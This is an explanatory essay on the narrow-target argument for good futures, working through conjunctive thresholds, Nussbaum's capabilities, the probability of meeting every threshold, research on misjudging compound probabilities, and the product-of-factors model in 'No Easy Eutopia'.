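# Conjunctive Thresholds and the Narrow-Target Argument for Good Futures

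## Thresholds that must all be met, and the argument in brief

Something meets a conjunctive standard only if it reaches a minimum on every item of a list. The narrow-target argument applies such a standard to humanity's long-run future. Suppose a future counts as good only if it is good enough in many separate respects, such as freedom, happiness and the treatment of digital beings (minds that run on computers). Failure in any one respect then disqualifies it, so the chance of a good future can be small even when success in each respect is likely on its own.

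Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend a closely related argument in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. They treat the value of a future as the product of several roughly independent factors. The version with thresholds is simpler, and its assumptions are easier to see.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has worked out a conjunctive standard in detail, though for a different purpose. She and the economist Amartya Sen are the main figures behind the Capabilities Approach, which judges a society by what each person in it is able to do and be. A capability is an opportunity rather than an outcome. In Sen's example, a person who fasts and a person who starves are equally short of food, but the one who fasts could choose to eat. Sen uses the idea mostly to compare people's quality of life and gives no fixed list of capabilities.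 Nussbaum wanted a theory of basic justice, so she needed both a list of capabilities and a minimum level of each.

Nussbaum argued in *Creating Capabilities* (2011) that a decent political order must secure to all citizens at least a threshold level of each of ten central capabilities. They are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason (forming one's own conception of the good and planning a life by it); affiliation with other people; living with concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment.

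Nussbaum's standard is conjunctive because it demands an ample level of all ten capabilities, and a nation cannot make up for a shortfall in one with a large amount of another, or with money. In her example, a citizen whose government violates her religious freedom has a claim against it even if she is comfortable, well fed and secure in every other respect. In Civil Service College's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum*, she describes each capability as a separate item, "not commensurable" with the others, meaning that no common unit measures them all.

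Justice requires meeting all ten thresholds on this account, but meeting them may not be enough. Nussbaum leaves open, for instance, how a just society should treat inequalities above the minimum. She also calls the list a proposal and allows critics to contest each item. She defends including play by pointing out that many women work a full day at a job and then do all the housework and care at home, which crowds out health, friendship and politics as well as leisure. The list excludes the ability to whistle Yankee Doodle Dandy while standing on one's head, because a life without it is no less worthy of human dignity.

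Nussbaum leaves the exact level of each threshold to each nation and asks for one that is "aspirational but not utopian". If a constitution-maker sets it too high, no country can meet it under present conditions, and if it is too low, every country passes even though some people still live without dignity. Anyone who applies a conjunctive standard to the future must also decide how high to set the thresholds, and much of the argument's force depends on that decision.

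Nussbaum's standard is about what governments owe to living people, and she attaches no probabilities to it. It is also a minimum, so a future could put everyone above all ten thresholds and still, in Moorhouse and MacAskill's view, lose much of its potential value, for example by staying small when it could have been vast. Her list therefore shows that a serious ethical theory can require every threshold to be met, but not that the right standard for the far future does.

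### The terms

A dimension is one respect in which a future can go well or badly, and its threshold is the minimum level a future must reach on that dimension. The number of dimensions on the list is n, so n is 10 for Nussbaum's list. The per-dimension odds, written p, are the probability that a future clears the threshold on a given dimension. If p is 0.9, nine futures in ten clear that threshold.

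A threshold turns a matter of degree into a pass or a fail. A future that just misses it counts the same as one that falls far short, and exceeding it earns no extra credit. Pure pass-or-fail scoring simplifies even Nussbaum's theory, which illustrates it best. Where a country cannot yet lift everyone above a threshold, she wants it to start moving people closer immediately, for instance by equalising access to primary schooling before it can afford secondary schooling for all.

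### The chance of clearing every threshold

What the argument needs is a joint probability, the probability that several things all happen. It is easy to confuse this with a conditional probability, the probability that one thing happens given that another has. Orloff and Bloom, in *Conditional Probability, Independence and Bayes' Theorem*, a course reading from MIT, bring out the difference with three tosses of a fair coin. The probability of three heads is 1/8. Once we learn that the first toss came up heads, it rises to 1/4, because only two tosses are still in doubt. The definition is

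P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is not zero.

Multiplying both sides by P(B) gives the joint probability of two events, and repeating the step for a longer list gives the chain rule:

P(all) = P(A1) × P(A2 given A1) × P(A3 given A1 and A2) × ... × P(An given all the earlier ones).

Here A1 is the event that a future clears the first threshold, A2 that it clears the second, and so on. The rule holds for any events as long as the conditional probabilities exist, and the order of the list doesn't affect the result. But using the rule requires numbers few people have. To apply it to Nussbaum's list, someone would have to estimate how likely a future is to secure play, given that it has already secured the eight capabilities before it.

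We can ignore the conditions and multiply the separate probabilities, P(A1) × P(A2) × ... × P(An), if the events are independent. Two events are independent if learning that one occurred does not change the probability of the other, so that P(A2 given A1) equals P(A2). When events are not independent, this product can be too high or too low.

If you draw two cards from a shuffled deck, the first has a 1/4 probability of being a spade, and so does the second if nobody has looked at the first. Multiplying these gives 1/16, or 6.25%, which is slightly higher than the true probability that both are spades. If the first card is a spade, only 12 of the remaining 51 cards are spades, so Orloff and Bloom calculate the true probability as 1/4 × 12/51, or about 5.9%.

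A lecture from the University of Washington, *Independence + Chain Rule* (2026), gives an example where multiplying the separate probabilities produces too low a figure. A die roll decides between a fair coin and one that lands heads 85% of the time, and the chosen coin is flipped twice. Before the roll, each flip has a 67.5% chance of heads, so multiplying gives 45.6% for two heads. The true figure is 48.6%, because a head on the first flip is evidence that the biased coin is in use, which makes a second head more likely. Once we know which coin it is, the flips are independent. If we extend the example to ten flips, multiplying gives about 2% for ten heads, while the correct figure is about 10%.

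With more than two events, independence also becomes a stronger demand than it looks. Roll a red die and a blue die, and consider three events: the red die shows 3, the blue die shows 5, the sum is 7. Any two of these are independent. Yet all three can never happen together, since 3 and 5 make 8, while the plain product gives 1/216. Checking dimensions pair by pair is therefore not enough. Mutual independence, the strong kind, requires the product rule to hold for every subset of the events, and a list of ten dimensions has 1,013 subsets with two or more members. (The plain product can also come out right by coincidence when some of the events are dependent, but nobody can count on that.)

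Nussbaum's own material suggests that the dimensions of a good society are not independent. She takes two ideas from Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit: a fertile functioning, which tends to promote other functionings, and a corrosive disadvantage, a deprivation that damages other areas of life. Her main case is Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat whose husband was abusive. His violence had harmed her health, her emotional life and her ability to plan. Access to credit then allowed her to stay away from him, find work, take part in politics and form friendships. In cases like hers, success on one dimension raises the chance of success on another.

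But capabilities can also compete. Some poor parents in India keep their children out of school because the family needs the wages to survive. The state of Kerala eased that conflict with flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the lost wages. These cases concern individual lives and present-day policy, and applying them to whole futures is a guess. But they do show that one capability can either support or undermine another, and that institutions can change which of these happens.

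The chance of clearing two thresholds depends on how the two are correlated, as well as on the odds of clearing each one. Suppose a future has an 80% chance of clearing the threshold for freedom and an 80% chance of clearing the one for happiness. If the two are independent, it has a 64% chance of clearing both. If 95% of free futures are also happy, the chance is 76%. If freedom makes happiness somewhat less likely, and only 75% of free futures are happy, the chance is 60%.

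### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A future is good only if it clears the threshold on every dimension on the list.
2. The list has n dimensions.
3. A future clears the threshold on each dimension with probability p, which is less than 1.
4. The dimensions are independent of one another.
5. n is large.

Therefore, good futures are rare.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. If the dimensions are independent, the chain rule gives pⁿ as the probability of meeting all n thresholds, and for any p below 1 this shrinks towards zero as n grows. The closer p is to 1, the larger n must be for pⁿ to be small. Using the same p for every dimension only simplifies the calculation, since unequal probabilities are multiplied in the same way. Because the first premise is an "only if" claim, pⁿ is an upper bound on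 the probability of a good future, and the probability is lower still if a good future also needs something that the list leaves out.

The premises differ in kind. The claim that every threshold is necessary is ethical, and no discovery about how societies develop could establish it. Someone who thinks great happiness can make up for a modest shortfall in freedom rejects it. Independence is an empirical claim once the dimensions and their thresholds are fixed. Orloff and Bloom warn that independence has to be checked even for coin tosses, because a coin that lands in honey may behave differently on the next toss.

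The other premises mix ethical and factual questions. Which dimensions belong on the list is an ethical question, but a dimension on which every likely future succeeds contributes a factor of 1 and leaves the product unchanged, and whether there are such dimensions is a factual question. The probability p of success on each dimension depends both on where ethics sets the threshold and on how often futures meet it, so a stricter moral view lowers p without any change in what is likely to happen. It is therefore risky to take the thresholds from a demanding theory and the odds from a general sense that things tend to turn out fairly well.

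### Rare by default, or unlikely to happen?

"Good futures are rare" can mean that they make up a small share of what would happen by default, or that humanity will probably not get one. The first claim does not establish the second.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue only about what happens by default. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a mostly-great future as one with at least half the value of that, on a scale where extinction counts as zero. They ask how likely mostly-great futures are if humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about whatever is best. They call the target narrow if this probability is very low, which they suggest means under 1%. They conclude that the target is probably narrow, but add that this does not make humanity unlikely to hit it.

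A companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), calls it a mistake to conclude that a good future is unlikely just because the target is narrow. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, but natural selection has produced wings more than once.

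The overall chance of a good future is the average of its chance with a serious, coordinated effort and its chance without one, weighted by how likely the effort is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of default futures (those without the effort) are good, that the effort has a 20% chance of happening, and that it would succeed half the time. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 11%. Getting from "rare by default" to "unlikely to happen" therefore requires a further premise, that people will not make the effort or that it would mostly fail.

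In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, then lowered it slightly to between 5% and 10%. These are personal judgements about average value, so they do not translate directly into a probability of a good future. An average of 10% could come from a 10% chance of the best outcome and a 90% chance of a worthless one, or from the certainty of an outcome worth 10% of the best.

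The distinction also affects what p should be. If p is estimated assuming no special effort to make the future go well, it can support only the claim about defaults. If the estimate allows for such an effort, it is relevant to what will actually happen, but independence is harder to defend because the effort would probably raise the chances on many dimensions at once.

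## How the chance falls when the dimensions are independent

If a thousand possible futures each have a 90% chance of clearing each of ten thresholds, about 900 will clear the first. If the dimensions are independent, clearing the first threshold doesn't change a future's chance of clearing the second, so about 810 of those 900 will clear the second too. About 729 will clear the first three, and about 349 will clear all ten.

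In general, with the same odds p on all n dimensions,

P(all) = p × p × ... × p = pⁿ.

### A geometric fall

The chance falls geometrically, meaning that each added dimension multiplies it by the same factor, p, and so removes the same share of what is left. At p = 0.9, the first dimension lowers the chance by ten percentage points and the tenth lowers it by fewer than four (from 38.7% to 34.9%), but both remove a tenth of what remained. The chance never reaches zero, however many dimensions are added.

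| Per-dimension odds (p) | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 | Dimensions that halve the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.001% | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% | 7.7% | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 69 |

Most people would call both a 90% chance and a 99% chance "very likely", but the difference between them matters more as dimensions are added. Over five dimensions, the overall chance is 59% if each has a 90% chance and 95% if each has a 99% chance. Over fifty, it is about 0.5% and 60%. Anyone who applies the argument to a long list of dimensions therefore needs fairly precise estimates of p, and a general impression that things tend to go well is not enough.

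In the table, five dimensions at 0.9, ten at 0.95 and fifty at 0.99 all give a chance of about 60%. The average number of missed thresholds, n × (1 − p), is one half in all three cases. When p is close to 1, the chance of missing none is roughly e^(−n(1−p)), where e is about 2.718, so it depends almost entirely on that average. Doubling the number of dimensions while halving the risk of failure on each therefore barely changes the chance. With ten dimensions at 0.9, futures miss one threshold on average, and a conjunctive standard counts even one miss as failure.

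### Working backwards from the overall chance

To find how many dimensions halve the chance, set pʰ equal to 1/2 and take natural logarithms of both sides. That gives

h = ln 2 / (−ln p),

which is about 6.6 at p = 0.9 and 69 at p = 0.99. A handy approximation is to divide 70 by the percentage risk of failure on each dimension. A 1% risk gives 70 dimensions and a 10% risk gives 7, both close to the exact figures. Fifty dimensions at 0.9 amount to about seven and a half halvings, which is how a set of likely successes ends up at half a percent.

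Under the same formula, an overall chance of T requires a chance of T^(1/n) on each dimension. A 50% chance of clearing all the thresholds requires a chance of about 93.3% on each if there are ten, and about 98.6% if there are fifty. A 90% overall chance allows a risk of failure on each dimension of only about 1% with ten thresholds and 0.2% with fifty.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's 1% mark for a narrow target is a useful comparison, though it applies to mostly-great futures rather than to futures that clear a list of thresholds. The overall chance drops below 1% only if p is below about 0.63 with ten dimensions, or below about 0.91 with fifty. At p = 0.9, it takes 44 dimensions to bring the chance below 1%. So with a list as short as Nussbaum's and a 90% chance on each item, a good future is less likely than not, but its chance is still far above 1%. Anyone using this arithmetic to argue for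 a really narrow target has to defend a much longer list or much lower odds on each item.

### When the odds are unequal

Real dimensions are unlikely to all have the same odds, and if they differ, using their average as p overstates the overall chance. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the product of n non-negative numbers is never larger than their average raised to the power n, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are the same.

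Two dimensions are enough to see why. Suppose their odds average a, with one above the average by d and the other below it by d. Their product is

(a + d) × (a − d) = a² − d²,

which is less than a² unless d is zero. The same step works inside a longer list. Whenever two of the odds differ, replacing both with their average leaves the overall average alone and raises the product (as long as none of the other odds is zero). Only a list with equal odds throughout leaves no room for an improvement of this kind.

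Small differences cost little. Five dimensions at 0.95 and five at 0.85 give 34%, against 35% for ten at 0.9. One weak dimension costs much more:

- Nine dimensions at 0.95 and one at 0.45 also average 0.9, but the chance of clearing all ten is 28%.
- Nine at 0.99 and one at 0.09 have the same average again and give 8%.
- Nine certain successes and one certain failure give zero.

A product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest term, because every other term is at most 1. If a future has a 5% chance of treating digital beings well enough, its chance of clearing every threshold is at most 5%, whatever happens on the other dimensions. This limit also holds when the dimensions are not independent, because the futures that clear every threshold are a subset of those that clear the hardest one.

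A good future can therefore be rare either because many small risks add up or because one threshold is very hard to clear. Evidence about how many dimensions there are matters for the first argument but has little bearing on the second, which could hold even if every other dimension were safe. Someone who argues from one hard threshold needs to show that a good future requires clearing it and that futures tend to miss it.

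An improvement of a given size also helps most when made to the weakest dimension. In the list with nine dimensions at 0.95 and one at 0.45, raising the weak one by five points lifts the overall chance from 28.4% to 31.5%. Raising one of the strong ones by the same amount, to certainty, lifts it only to 29.9%.

### Why the results seem too low

Ten independent events that are each 90% likely have about a 35% chance of all happening. The chance feels higher than that, and psychologists have studied this feeling since at least the 1960s. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, asked people to choose between gambles, some of which depended on a single event and others on a series of events. She found that people's estimates for a compound event stay too close to the probability of its components, so they overestimate the chance that everything in a series happens.

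Her study became well known through Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a review of the mental shortcuts people use to judge probabilities. They describe three of her gambles:

- drawing one red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red, a 50% chance;
- drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag in which 90% are red, putting the marble back after each draw, a 48% chance;
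- drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10% are red, again putting it back each time, a 52% chance.

A significant majority preferred the seven reds in a row to the single draw. People also tended to prefer the single draw to the chance of at least one red in seven, so they bet on the less likely event both times. Seven draws at 0.9 is just past the halving number of 6.6, so the run of reds was only slightly worse than the single draw, and people did not notice. They also underrated the chance of at least one red, which has the same structure as the chance that something goes wrong on at least one of seven dimensions when each carries a 10% risk.

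Tversky and Kahneman explain both errors by anchoring, the tendency to start from a number at hand and adjust it too little. Here people start from the 90% chance of a single success and don't adjust far enough down. In another demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then guessed.

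The marble bets show the direction of the error but give little indication of its size, because the gambles were only two percentage points apart. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked for numerical estimates. Paid volunteers, recruited through a university newspaper in Oregon, judged the chance that three independent events would all occur. Most saw pictures of three spinners, each with a black sector, and estimated how likely all three arrows were to stop in the black, while one group saw only percentages. When the true chance was 0.002, the average estimate was at least five times too high, even among the people who handled the task best. Participants judged single spinners fairly accurately, though they tended to overestimate the smallest sectors, so their main difficulty was combining the probabilities.

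Only 22.3% of Fischhoff's participants kept all twelve of their estimates at or below the odds of the least likely event in the set. He also varied the odds on individual spinners while keeping their product fixed. A chance of 0.125 could come from three spinners at 0.5, or from spinners at about 0.25, 0.59 and 0.84. Among the more consistent participants, estimates were twice as high for equal sectors as for the most unequal ones, apparently because a single small sector caught their attention. The group that saw percentages did not show this pattern. If people judge futures in a similar way, a list of uniformly decent odds will look safer than a list with one clearly low number, even when the two are equally unlikely to succeed.

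Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested whether experience reduces this overestimation. Twenty-nine students in Basel, most of whom had taken a statistics course, watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes and then estimated the chance of particular draws. They overestimated single draws by 3 to 4 percentage points on average and pairs of draws by 17 to 18. A second round of watching and estimating made them better at ranking the pairs but did not reduce the overestimation.

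A weighted average of the two probabilities predicted most participants' answers better than multiplication did. If the lower probability gets a weight of 0.8, as Nilsson and colleagues assumed, then probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 average to 0.56, while the true chance of both is 0.40. Averaging can't give a result below the lowest probability, although the product is almost always below it. For ten dimensions at 0.9 each, averaging would give 90%, the same as for one. In a second experiment, reminding participants of the individual probabilities reduced their overestimation, which suggests that writing the probabilities down helps.

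Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, found that people overestimated the probability of conjunctions of unique events as well as repeated ones, whether or not the events were causally linked. They used different strategies in different situations, and all of these led to estimates that were too high. The result for unique events matters here because a threshold for the long-run future is nothing like an artificial, repeated task such as drawing marbles or spinning a spinner.

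These experiments weaken the objection that the narrow-target argument's figures are too low to be believable, since people would probably find them too low even if they were right. But the experiments don't show that the figures are right, because the spinners and marbles were independent by design. If success on one dimension of the future makes success on others more likely, an estimate above pⁿ may be correct.

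### How this differs from the Linda problem

The best-known experiment on conjunctions concerns a different mistake, which is judging a conjunction to be more likely than one of its parts. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a single, outspoken and very bright woman of 31. She had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it.

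The Linda problem involves no multiplication and no stated odds. The students ranked a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, which it can't be, whether or not the parts are independent. Bar-Hillel's participants preferred a 48% chance of drawing seven red marbles in a row to a 50% chance on a draw from a different bag. That preference doesn't break the rule about conjunctions, but they didn't reduce the odds enough over the seven draws.

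The two mistakes also have different causes. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the Linda result to resemblance: the description fits a feminist, so adding "feminist" makes the option seem more fitting. When they described her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the options correctly. The marble bets included no such description. The two mistakes can still overlap, since many of Fischhoff's participants rated conjunctions as more likely than their least likely part in a task that used only spinners.

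Both mistakes can affect how people think about good futures. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group, mostly professional analysts, how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The average answer was 0.14%. A second group, asked about a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations, gave an average of 0.47%, although adding the invasion could only make the event less likely. A detailed picture of a flourishing civilisation may likewise seem more credible as each new detail makes it more coherent, even though each detail also adds another way for it to fail.

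## The product-of-factors model in "No Easy Eutopia"

Before Moorhouse and MacAskill, Williams (2015) multiplied the probabilities of many likely successes to conclude that achieving all of them is unlikely. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, which they cite, argues that present-day liberal Western societies, particularly the United States, are probably doing something terribly wrong without realising it.

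Williams counts wrongdoing as a moral catastrophe if it is serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult), it is large in scale (he has in mind about a million victims a year), and many members of society share responsibility for it. One of his two arguments is inductive. Nearly every earlier society had moral blind spots, so ours probably does too. The Romans, for example, congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people.

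He calls his other argument the Disjunctive Worry. He asks readers to imagine a society that runs exactly as they think best. Even that society, he argues, would probably be committing some catastrophe, because there are so many ways to go wrong. It could be mistaken about which beings have moral standing, what treatment harms them, how much promises matter, how to balance different people's claims, how to respond to injustice, how much help the rich owe the poor, or what the living owe to later generations. Many of these questions allow errors in opposite directions, such as punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently. There may also be errors nobody has thought of yet.

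Williams illustrates the worry with 15 independent propositions, each stating that some practice is not morally catastrophic. Someone who is 95% confident in each should be about 46% confident (0.95¹⁵) that all 15 are true. They can therefore consistently think that each practice is probably not catastrophic and that at least one probably is.

He considers these figures very conservative because the real list is longer, some errors have a more than 5% chance, and many are mutually exclusive rather than independent. The first two reasons matter a great deal, since either thirty propositions at 95% or fifteen at 90% would lower the figure to about 21%. The third hardly matters, since the chance of avoiding all fifteen errors only falls from 46% to 45% if fourteen of them form seven pairs of opposites.

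The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Williams says the only way to escape his argument is to find a systematic reason why moral catastrophes are impossible. If there are no moral facts, for example, all the scenarios are ruled out at once. Less drastic views could also settle several questions together. The view that only self-aware beings have a right to life, for instance, bears on both abortion and the slaughter of animals.

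His 46% also differs from the odds in the narrow-target argument because it is a degree of confidence in moral claims about existing practices, not the share of possible futures that turn out well.

### From wrongdoing to lost value

Moorhouse and MacAskill take the term "moral catastrophe" from Williams but change its meaning. They use it mainly for a large loss of value, which need not be anyone's fault. For example, it would be a moral catastrophe if ignorance or lack of interest kept a society from being vastly better.

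"No Easy Eutopia" argues that the world today is in a moral catastrophe according to many different outlooks. Most religious views hold that most people follow the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and socialists to extreme inequality. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves add factory farming, whose suffering they think may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries. These examples suggest that a society can lose much of its potential value through one flaw, and that many of its members may not see it, though they don't imply that the world is worse than nothing.

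To test the possible reply that wealth and freedom will fix all this, the essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live as they like, with no war, a restored natural environment and very little suffering among animals or digital beings. It then lists ways such a future could still fall far short.

The simplest factor is size. If the value of a future grows with the number of flourishing lives in it, a civilisation confined to one solar system could be worth less than a billionth of one that fills a galaxy, even if nobody in the smaller civilisation felt that anything was missing. Population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, adds further ways for a future to fall short. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the best use of fixed resources may be a vast number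 of moderately happy beings. Critical-level views count only wellbeing above some positive minimum and subtract the shortfall of any life below it. On those views, a future full of happy but very short-lived digital beings could be worse than an empty one.

If people own digital beings as they own software today, those beings could have far worse lives than they might have had, or owning them could be wrong even if they enjoy their work. Giving them full rights is also risky, because digital populations can grow quickly and would soon hold most of the votes. On views that give special importance to human values, this could mean losing nearly all of the future's value.

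The essay's next example is wellbeing. Hedonists think it consists of good experiences, objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and others identify it with getting what one wants. These theories mostly agree on how to help people today, since health and money promote wellbeing on all three. They would recommend different things to a civilisation able to design new minds. A hedonist might consider a universe of machines in constant bliss nearly ideal, while an objective-list theorist might consider it nearly worthless.

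The last longer example is the allocation of space. The first wave of settlement could claim almost all the resources that civilisation will ever have. If the first to arrive may keep them, a few people might end up owning most of the reachable universe. An equal division among everyone then alive would give much of it to people who waste it. Some environmentalists would regard any large-scale settlement as a catastrophe, while people who think flourishing lives are better than barren rock would think it an enormous waste to leave the stars as a nature reserve.

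A shorter list follows. Future societies might tolerate too much suffering, ban the most valuable goods, fill the universe with near-identical lives when variety matters, allow deep inequality, or use up resources too fast. They might also get more exotic questions wrong:

- whether to engage in acausal trade, meaning cooperation with distant civilisations that they can never contact, based on reasoning about what those civilisations would do;
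- whether we live in a simulation, and whether to bargain with whoever runs it;
- how to handle the possibility of infinite value;
- how much to reflect before fixing their values permanently.

To show how large one such error could be, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a society that discounts each successive year by 2% when it should not discount at all. Such a society would agree to make next year better by some amount and every year from 2300 onwards worse by half as much. If the losses last a million years, they add up to roughly half a million times the gain. (The essay starts the losses in 2250, which is slightly too early: even after discounting, they would come to about 1.2 times the gain, and the society would refuse.)

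These examples make it plausible that many moral views have some way of losing most value in a rich and contented society, but they don't establish how often this would happen. The items also can't all count as errors on the same view, since a strict hedonist has no reason to care about variety or inequality for their own sake. "No Easy Eutopia" leaves the discussion of deliberate efforts to avoid such mistakes to Forethought's companion essay.

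### A scale made of gambles

"Losing most value" requires a scale on which one future can be worth half as much as another. Moorhouse and MacAskill construct one from gambles, with extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1. A future F has value p if F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives a best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. For example, common-sense utopia would have a value of 0.3 if having it for certain were exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

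Denying that common-sense utopia is mostly-great therefore means accepting the uncomfortable conclusion that a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction is better than a guarantee of a hundred billion wonderfully happy lives. "No Easy Eutopia" acknowledges that, for this reason, its view is not intuitively obvious. It also distinguishes hoping for such a gamble from choosing it, because taking enormous risks on other people's behalf may be wrong even when the expected result is better.

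The scale exists only for moral views that can compare any two gambles and whose rankings satisfy the other standard axioms of expected utility theory. (One of these axioms is called "independence", but it concerns preferences between gambles, not the statistical independence of dimensions.) Moorhouse and MacAskill call the requirement that every pair be comparable a very substantive assumption. Anyone who agrees with Nussbaum that the elements of a good life have no common measure may well doubt it.

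The gambles also clarify what it means to multiply factors. Suppose two futures are alike except that one scores 1 for diversity and the other 0.5. The product model makes the second half as valuable, so getting it for certain would be no better than a coin flip between the first and extinction. A score of 0.5 therefore means a flaw bad enough to be worth a 50% risk of extinction to avoid, not a moderate amount of diversity in the everyday sense.

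### The toy model

In the essay's model, the value V of a future is the product of its scores on N factors:

V = X₁ × X₂ × ... × X_N.

Each score is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill first observe that one low score can make the product small even when the average is high. They give the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be 0.71.

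"No Easy Eutopia" also observes that the mean of V falls as the number of factors, N, grows. Each factor has an expected score of 0.5, and the expected value of a product of independent factors is the product of their expected values, so the mean of V is (1/2)^N. With five factors it is 1/32, or about 0.03. The average of a future's scores is still expected to be 0.5, however many factors there are.

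Finding the share of futures above a given value v takes one more step. The negative logarithm of a uniform score follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of N such terms. The distribution of that sum is a standard result (the gamma distribution), and it gives

P(V > v) = 1 − v × Σ (−ln v)^k / k!, summing over k from 0 to N − 1.

With one factor this is 1 − v. With five factors and v = 0.034, −ln v is 3.381, and the five terms of the sum are 1, 3.381, 5.717, 6.444 and 5.447. Their total, 21.99, times 0.034 is 0.748, so about 25% of futures score above 0.034, which matches the essay's 75th percentile. The formula also matches the essay's 99.9th percentile of about 0.48, with 0.1% of futures above that level.

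The distribution is very lopsided. The median future scores about 0.009, less than a third of the mean, and only about 27% of futures score above the mean.

### How many futures are mostly-great?

The essay doesn't calculate how many futures in its toy model would be mostly-great. Its standard, half the value of the 99.99th percentile, gives these results:

| Factors (N) | Score of a best feasible future | Score needed to be mostly-great | Share of futures that are mostly-great | Mean value, relative to a best feasible future |
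|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 4% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.08% | 0.9% |

If the best feasible future is set at the 99.99th percentile, the share of futures that reach half its value is 1.5% with four factors and below 1% with five. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest 1% as the threshold for a narrow target. In their toy model, however, they set the best feasible future at the 99.9th percentile. With that lower benchmark, 1.6% of futures with five factors reach half its value, and it takes seven factors to bring the share below 1%. The 1% threshold is only a suggestion, so it doesn't matter much which side of it a toy model falls on, but a small change in the benchmark can move the result across it.

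The benchmark also falls as factors are added. With ten factors, a best feasible future scores only 0.11 out of 1. If "mostly-great" meant half of a perfect score instead, about 4 futures in a billion would qualify, compared with 0.08% under the essay's definition. The share can never fall below 0.01%, because the benchmark is a percentile of the same distribution and the top 0.01% of futures always qualify. This floor applies only to the toy model. In the essay's full definitions, the percentile is taken over all futures, but the target is narrow if few futures qualify without special effort. If nearly all the best futures require such effort, the share among futures without it could be smaller than 0.01%.

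A low score is also relative to what is possible. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* stresses that a future could achieve a tiny fraction of that potential and still be far better than today's world, with joy and freedom that are entirely real.

The last column of the table matters for deciding what to work on. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) supposes for illustration that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and similar catastrophes, and that if it avoids them, the future is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing the risk of catastrophe would add 2% of the best feasible value, while making surviving futures as good as possible would add 72%, 36 times as much.

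*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical reply, argues that the product model would make this ratio astronomically larger. With hundreds of factors, the average future might have around 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one, so improving the future would take priority even if it were almost impossible. That doesn't follow in the toy model, because the score of a best feasible future also falls as factors are added. With 200 factors the mean is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, but the 99.99th percentile is even lower, at about 10⁻⁶⁶, because most of the mean comes from a few futures too rare to affect the percentile. Relative to a best feasible future, the mean reaches a minimum of roughly 0.1% with a few dozen factors, then rises and passes 100% at around 120. An average worth more than the "best feasible" future can't guide priorities, so the toy model can't support conclusions about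 very long lists in either direction.

### How much the uniform scores matter

Good futures are rare in the model partly because it assumes a uniform distribution for each factor, not only because there are many factors. Under that distribution, half of all futures score below 0.5 on any given factor, and such a score alone removes more than half of a future's value. "No Easy Eutopia" argues that serious errors are easy to make, but its examples don't show that they are that common. The essay offers the uniform distribution only as part of a toy model.

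Changing this assumption greatly changes the result. Suppose value is still a product of independent factors, and each score is now the ninth root of a uniform random number, which keeps it between 0 and 1 but raises its average to 0.9. Then about 80% of futures with five factors are mostly-great, and 34% of those with ten.

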